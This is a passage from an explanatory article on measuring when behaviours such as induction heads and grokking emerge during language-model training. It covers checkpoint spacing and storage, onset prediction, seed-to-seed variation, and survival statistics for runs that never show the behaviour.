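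Reusing the seed does not guarantee an exact rerun, because some GPU operations can give slightly different results each time. Truong turned on deterministic versions of these operations and checked that repeated runs matched in every weight, optimiser value and output. Checking accuracy alone would not have been enough, since two different models can have the same accuracy. He also warns that loading a checkpoint can leave two branches sharing the same memory, so that training one branch changes the checkpoint the other will start from.

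The second pass doubles the compute, which few people could afford for a large model. A compromise is to save complete checkpoints, including the optimiser state, at wide intervals and later rerun only the stretch that contains the onset.

Storage is the main reason for wide intervals. A model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each takes 14 gigabytes per checkpoint. At that size, Pythia's schedule of 154 checkpoints would take about 2.2 terabytes, and saving every 100 steps for 143,000 steps would take about 20 terabytes. Checkpoints that allow training to resume exactly are larger. If the optimiser keeps two averages and a more precise copy of each weight, at four bytes each, these add 84 gigabytes, bringing each checkpoint to 98 gigabytes. Twenty such checkpoints would take about 2 terabytes, nearly as much as the weights alone at all 154 steps.

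### Predicting where to test

Researchers who are about to train a model can save storage if they know roughly when the behaviour will emerge. For induction heads, *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* offers an equation that needs only the batch size B, in sequences, and the context length C, in tokens:

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

where U is the number of training steps at which the induction score begins to rise. The team fitted it to 35 models: small GPT-2 models that they trained with different batch sizes and context lengths, and six Pythia models. Adding the number of parameters did not improve the prediction.

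Doubling the batch size reduces the predicted number of steps by 23%. But each step then uses twice as many tokens, so the predicted onset comes 55% later in tokens. Measuring training in steps rather than tokens could therefore change which of two runs appears to form induction heads first.

The team trained six of the configurations with three seeds each, which allows a rough check of the equation. The last column below gives the average onset over the seeds, converted from the logarithms in the paper.

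| Batch size | Context length | Predicted step | Measured step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 16,000 | 20,300 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,800 | 6,700 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,900 | 3,200 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,900 | 2,900 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,350 | 970 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 810 | 810 |

The errors reach nearly 40%, even though the fit included one seed from each of these configurations. When the team cross-validated the equation on models left out of the fit, it explained between 77% and 93% of the variation in log steps. The equation is accurate enough to choose where to save checkpoints, but not to replace the tests.

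For Pythia's batch size of 1,024 sequences and context length of 2,048 tokens, the equation gives about step 400. The induction score was still near zero at step 512, so this estimate is too early by at least a fifth. It would still have been useful for choosing checkpoints before training, since saving every 50 steps from step 200 to step 1,200 would have taken 21 checkpoints and covered the whole gap in which the heads formed.

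Models with a context of 16 tokens or fewer never formed induction heads, but the equation still predicts an onset at about step 37,600 for a batch size of 16 and a context of 16 tokens. The equation also leaves out the learning rate, which the team kept the same in all the GPT-2 runs. They suspect that very long contexts could delay induction heads, because the model has to find the right token among more distractors, so the equation may fail for such contexts.

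Most behaviours have no such equation. If a behaviour has a known precursor, developers can measure the precursor during training and save checkpoints more often once it appears. In the small models of *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, the precursor typically crossed its threshold about 84% of the way to the onset of copying. If the precursor crossed at step 5,000, copying would be expected around step 5,900, and the paper's range for new runs would put it between about 5,550 and 6,800. Saving checkpoints frequently over that range would probably capture the onset, if the ratio holds for the model being trained.

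A precursor with a very long lead is less useful for this purpose. RankMe had recovered by step 1,000 on the logic puzzles, tens of thousands of steps before accuracy reached 24%. Billa also found that RankMe could not predict the order in which a model would learn tasks of similar difficulty. A continuous score, such as the log-probability of the right answer, may be a better guide. On his eight tasks, accuracy took 3 to 15 times as long to reach 50% as the log-probability took to get halfway through its rise. Developers could start saving checkpoints more often when the log-probability begins to climb, but with such a wide range they might have to continue for a long time.

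### Checking whether the spacing changed the result

Researchers can test the effect of spacing by leaving out every second checkpoint and repeating the analysis. If two events then seem to happen together, or a gradual change looks like a jump, the conclusion depends on the spacing. If the conclusion stays the same, more closely spaced checkpoints might still change it, but there is less reason to expect that.

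*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) provides a partial check of this kind. Xu tested three models with about a billion active parameters for induction heads and for attention sinks, which are heads that attend mostly to the first token regardless of the text. He tested each model at roughly ten training steps, spaced logarithmically. In Pythia 1B, both were absent at step 512 and present at step 3,000. Xu attributes this coincidence to the spacing rather than concluding that they form together, and says that finer checkpoints between those two steps would be needed.

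His paper includes one of them. To calibrate his threshold, Xu also measured induction in Pythia 1B at five other steps, beginning with step 1,000. At that step, the strongest head attended to the correct token 125 times as much as uniform attention would. His threshold for an induction head was 50 times, so the first one must have formed by then. This narrows the interval from 2,488 steps to 488 and agrees with the readings from the five smaller Pythia suites. The calibration did not cover attention sinks, so their place in the order is still unknown. Testing for them at the public checkpoints for steps 1,000 and 2,000 might settle it.

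The spacing also affects a claim about early warning in the same run. Xu found that the outputs of one future induction head began to vary in many more directions at 0.54 billion tokens, while its induction score crossed the threshold at 6.3 billion, which he describes as a lead of about 12 times. But each change could have come at any point after the previous test, which was at 0.13 billion tokens for the first and 1.07 billion for the second, so the lead could be anything from 2 to 47 times.

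Xu's most striking result on attention sinks needs the same caution. In OLMo 1B, the share of heads acting as sinks rose from 7% at 117 billion tokens to 70% at 264 billion, the next checkpoint he tested. A steady rise over the 147 billion tokens between them would have produced the same two numbers, so they don't establish the sharp phase transition Xu describes.

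## Repeating the run with different seeds

Testing closely spaced checkpoints narrows down when a behaviour emerges in one run. A second run with the same architecture, data and settings but a different seed may develop the behaviour at a different point, or not at all. A claim about a model size, and not just about one set of weights, needs several runs.

One failed run is very weak evidence that models of that size lack the behaviour. Suppose that models trained from a share p of seeds would learn it within the training budget. A single run then fails with probability 1 − p. If p is 70%, three in ten researchers who train a single model will see it fail, and some of them will wrongly conclude that the model is too small. At the 95% confidence level, one failed run rules out only values of p above 95%. Baherwani and colleagues' copying results for small Pythia models varied between seeds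 in this way.

### Two clusters of runs

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers of several sizes on two tasks, changing only the seed between models of the same size. One task was counting up from one number to another (250 seeds per size), and the other was adding numbers and writing the digits of the answer in reverse order (200 seeds per size). They tested the models on longer problems than any in training. For addition, the training problems had lengths up to 35 and the test problems had length 40.

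At many sizes the scores formed two clusters, one high and one low. If a curve plots one run per size, each point at those sizes comes from one cluster or the other. The curve jumps when a model at one size lands in the low cluster and the next size up lands in the high one, and it rises gently when both land in the same cluster. On the counting task, seed 93 gave one of the most abrupt curves and seed 205 one of the straightest. The seed numbers have no significance, since the same number gives unrelated initial weights in models of different sizes.

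On the addition task, the most common score jumped at a certain model size. The share of runs with at least 20% accuracy, and the average score of those runs, mostly rose gradually. A steady increase in the chance of success can therefore look like a threshold.

Some thresholds were real, though. No one-layer model of any width learned to count beyond its training length, although these models were almost perfect at the lengths they had trained on. For addition, the smallest models that succeeded had three layers when the team varied depth, and two attention heads per layer when the team varied width. Most seeds succeeded only at larger sizes, so a researcher with one run per size would probably have overestimated the minimum size.

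An average over all the seeds can mislead too. As the counting models got wider, their mean accuracy fell before it rose again. The mean fell because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving throughout.

Zhao and colleagues also looked for clusters in larger language models, where training hundreds from scratch would take too much compute. They instead made 80 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, an already trained model with half a billion parameters, and randomised the last attention layer and the output layer differently in each. They then trained the copies on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. When MMLU made up 5% of the mix, most copies scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format. At 10%, one cluster stayed near zero and the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. Above 20%, every copy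 scored around 25% or higher. Much of the apparent emergence was therefore the model learning the answer format.

In their third experiment, they trained models to turn statements into questions, with 80 seeds per configuration. Most six-layer models learned the English rule and scored 100% on the test. Some scored zero because they had learned to move the first auxiliary verb in the sentence instead of the main one.

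The clusters remained when the team replaced accuracy with continuous loss measures, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause them. In the language-model experiments, the training loss formed a single smooth cluster, so it could not replace the test here either.

The evidence is strong for small models on artificial tasks but weaker for large models, because the 80 copies of Qwen shared nearly all their starting weights and were not pretrained independently. The study also compared finished models, so it does not show when each successful run learned its task.

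### Averaging onsets when some seeds fail

If some seeds succeed and others do not, researchers have to decide what to do with the failures. Here is an invented example. Ten seeds train for 10,000 steps. Six have onsets, at steps 2,000, 3,000, 4,000, 5,000, 6,000 and 7,000, and four never show the behaviour. Three common summaries give three answers:

| Summary | Result | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
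| Mean of the successes | 4,500 | How soon seeds learned, among those that learned by step 10,000 |
| Restricted mean | 6,700 | Average time without the behaviour during the first 10,000 steps |
| Kaplan–Meier median | 6,000 | The step by which half of all seeds had learned |

The mean of the successes underestimates the typical onset because it leaves out the four failed seeds, whose onsets, if they have any, come after step 10,000. The mean also depends on when the researcher stops the runs. If all ten had ended at step 5,000, it would have been 3,500, although no seed would have learned any faster. Failed cases may also differ from the others in ways that explain the failure, as Chen points out, so dropping them discards evidence about the cause.

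The restricted mean keeps every seed and counts each failure as 10,000 steps. If L is the cutoff and n the number of seeds, it is

(1/n) Σ min(T_i, L) = (27,000 + 40,000) / 10 = 6,700

This is the true average for the first 10,000 steps, but only a lower bound on the mean onset. If the behaviour would have emerged at step 12,000 in all four remaining seeds, the mean onset would be 7,500, and if it would have emerged at step 50,000, the mean would be 22,700. If it would never have emerged in them, the mean would not be finite. Reports of a restricted mean should therefore always state the cutoff. *Algorithm Runtime Prediction* (2012) criticises earlier work in its field for treating programs stopped at a time limit as if they had finished at that moment.

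The Kaplan–Meier method estimates S(t), the share of seeds that still lack the behaviour after step t. At each onset time T_j, let r_j be the number of seeds still running without the behaviour just before that step, and d_j the number that acquire it there. Then

S(t) = Π (1 − d_j / r_j), taken over all T_j ≤ t

In the example, S falls to 90% at step 2,000, 80% at step 3,000 and so on, reaching 50% at step 6,000, which is the median. Some programs give 6,500, the middle of the stretch where S is exactly 50%. The median would be the same whether the four failed seeds learned at step 10,001 or never. If fewer than half the seeds succeed, the median is undefined.

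When all the runs stop at the same step, S(t) is the fraction of seeds without the behaviour. The formula becomes useful when they stop at different steps. If one of the four failed runs had crashed at step 3,500, it would count in r_j for the onsets at steps 2,000 and 3,000 but not for later ones, leaving seven seeds just before step 4,000. The final value of S would be 34%, compared with 40% if the crashed run were counted as a full-length failure and 33% if it were deleted.

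The method assumes that runs are stopped for reasons unrelated to their onset, such as a random hardware fault. If researchers stop the runs that look least promising, the estimated onsets will be too early.

### A failed seed can reverse a ranking

Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026), in *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, report both kinds of mean for real runs. In grokking, a model fits its training examples first and gets new examples right only much later. The team trained small transformers on arithmetic modulo a prime number for up to 50,000 epochs, and defined onset as the first test in which accuracy on new sums exceeded 95%.

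Only eight of 25 runs of their standard one-layer model reached that point. Those eight took 37,350 epochs on average, and the restricted mean over all 25 was 45,952 epochs. The median over all 25 lies beyond the end of training, if it exists.

In another comparison, failures changed which setting looked faster. The two settings differed only in the factor by which the model multiplied its output scores before turning them into probabilities.

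| Multiplier | Runs that succeeded | Mean of successes | Restricted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 of 10 | 911 | 5,820 |
| 10 | 10 of 10 | 1,240 | 1,240 |

The single failed run contributes 5,000 of the 5,820 epochs in the first setting's restricted mean. With a cutoff at 10,000 epochs, that mean would have been 1,820, which is much closer to 1,240 but still worse. The first setting was faster when it worked, and one failure in ten is weak evidence that it works less often. Readers can see this only if the paper gives the number of successes alongside both means, as Hampton and colleagues do.

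The number of successes is also essential when nearly every run fails. *Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) measured how long learning agents took to recover after the controls of a simple game changed. One type of agent regained a score of 0.8 in one of 18 runs and 0.9 in none. The restricted mean recovery time was 87.0 thousand interactions for both scores, the same as the cutoff.

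Some apparent failures are runs that learned the behaviour and then lost it. In the grokking study, all 25 runs of a modified two-layer model passed 95% at some point, but only 20 were still above it at epoch 50,000.

### When every seed fails

If none of the ten seeds shows the behaviour, no summary can give an onset. The mean of the successes is undefined, the Kaplan–Meier curve stays at 100%, and the restricted mean equals the cutoff. For this reason, six of the sixteen settings in one of Hampton and colleagues' experiments have a restricted mean of exactly 50,000 epochs. *Sampling and Curvature in First-Exit Comparisons for Momentum SGD* (2026) warns that a ratio to such a number compares a result with the length of the experiment rather than with an observed event.

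The data do limit how common success could be. The formula used earlier for responses also works for independent seeds. If p is the share of seeds that would show the behaviour by the cutoff, its 95% upper limit after ten failures is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%

Up to about a quarter of seeds could therefore still learn the behaviour within the same budget. The limit falls slowly as the number of seeds grows:

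| Seeds, all without the behaviour | 95% upper limit on the share that would show it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

More test questions do not lower this limit, because 400 questions put to one model still test only one seed. The seeds should also vary every source of randomness that could affect the outcome. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Dodge and colleagues, which found that initial weights and data order contributed equally to differences in performance. Ten runs with different initial weights but the same data order may therefore make the outcome look more certain than it is.

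Ten seeds give only a rough estimate of the success rate, even when some succeed. Six successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from 26% to 88%. If another model size succeeds in ten out of ten, a difference at least that large would arise about 9% of the time (by Fisher's exact test) even if both sizes had the same success rate.

Fewer seeds may be enough to estimate an onset if every run succeeds. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, the standard deviation across three seeds was 2% to 16% of the onset step. Billa found a typical spread of 300 to 3,600 steps across three seeds on his harder tasks. Variation can be larger when a model is close to failing. In the grokking experiments of *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026), it was typically about 8% across five seeds, but it reached 18% for a configuration near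 the boundary, where chance can decide whether a model succeeds within 150,000 steps. A pilot with three seeds can show which situation applies.

### Later or never

We can't tell from a failed run alone whether more training would have helped, and the onset times of the other seeds don't settle it either. In the invented example, the last four seeds might still have learned after step 10,000, even though the lack of any onset between steps 7,000 and 10,000 might suggest that they never would.

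Suppose instead that every seed eventually learns, with the same small chance at every step. The ten seeds spent 67,000 steps in total without the behaviour and produced six onsets, or one per 11,167 steps. The four seeds without an onset trained for another 3,000 steps each after step 7,000, so we would expect 12,000 / 11,167, or about 1.07, onsets among them in that time. The chance of seeing none is e^(−1.07), about 34%. The data are therefore as compatible with all ten seeds eventually learning as with four never learning.

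The cure models mentioned earlier can estimate the share of runs that never have the event, but with ten seeds the estimate would depend mostly on the assumed shape of the curve, and real curves vary in shape. *On the Probability of First Success in Differential Evolution* (2026) applied the Kaplan–Meier method to repeated runs of an optimisation algorithm. On one problem, all 51 runs succeeded within a short period. On another, successes came at a nearly constant rate, and on a third, over 90% of runs had not succeeded when the budget ran out.

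To tell whether a behaviour would have emerged later or never, researchers need information beyond the onset times. For example, the robotics benchmark *PhAIL* (2026) treats an attempt as right-censored if time runs out while the robot is still working, but records an infinite completion time if an object falls where the robot cannot recover it. Researchers rarely have such clear evidence about a failed training run, unless they made success impossible from the start.

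### Runs designed to fail

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, a single-author preprint by Howe, includes such runs. Its main experiment compares 30 small transformers that could form induction heads with the 15 controls described earlier, which could not. A run counts as having learned to copy when having seen a sequence before improves the model's predictions by at least 2 nats on two tests in a row. The threshold is fixed because relative thresholds had failed, as mentioned earlier.

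In the 30 successful runs, the precursor (the previous-token head) crossed its own threshold a median of 975 steps before copying emerged, with a range of 825 to 1,125. Runs with an early precursor also learned to copy early (rank correlation 0.977). A threshold on training loss ranked the runs just as well, but the loss crossed it a median of only 50 steps before copying emerged, even though Howe picked the best threshold with hindsight. He then used 15 of the runs to set a prediction interval 300 steps wide, and the onsets of the other 15 all fell inside it.

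The 975 steps are specific to that set-up. Halving the learning rate made the gap 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size had a similar effect.

None of the 15 controls gave a false alarm, but by the same calculation as before, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 18%. That limit assumes future failures resemble these controls, and in the altered language described earlier, the precursor gave false alarms in all ten controls. The stricter rule, which also required an early improvement in copying, removed those false alarms and gave a median warning of 1,900 steps in the successful runs. Because it was tested on only ten controls, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 26%.

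Howe's three kinds of run without an onset need different treatment:

| Why the behaviour is missing | What an alarm means | How to count the run when estimating onsets |
|---|---|---|
| The budget was too short | It may have been correct | Right-censored at the last test |
| The model learned the wrong structure | It was probably false | Right-censored, with the structure reported |
| The researcher blocked the behaviour | It was false | Leave it out, because it is not an ordinary seed |

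Mixing up different kinds of runs distorts the results. If researchers treat runs with too short a budget as true negatives, a good precursor will seem to give false alarms. If they add blocked runs to the ordinary seeds, the behaviour will seem rarer and later than it is. If they test a precursor only on blocked runs that show no sign of progress, it will look more reliable than it is. In one of Howe's collections of grokking runs, some failed models had formed the necessary structure but could not use it. These models showed stronger signs of progress than successful models did before onset, and no forecasting rule could keep false alarms to 5%.

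For an ordinary failed seed, researchers can look for evidence of the cause. The question-forming models that scored zero are a good example of learning the wrong structure, because they consistently followed a different rule. If the behaviour appears when researchers continue the run, that can show the budget was too short. If the learning rate has already fallen close to zero, the extra steps will change little unless the researchers raise it again, which gives the extended run a different schedule from the original. If the behaviour still does not appear, the run remains right-censored, with a later cutoff.
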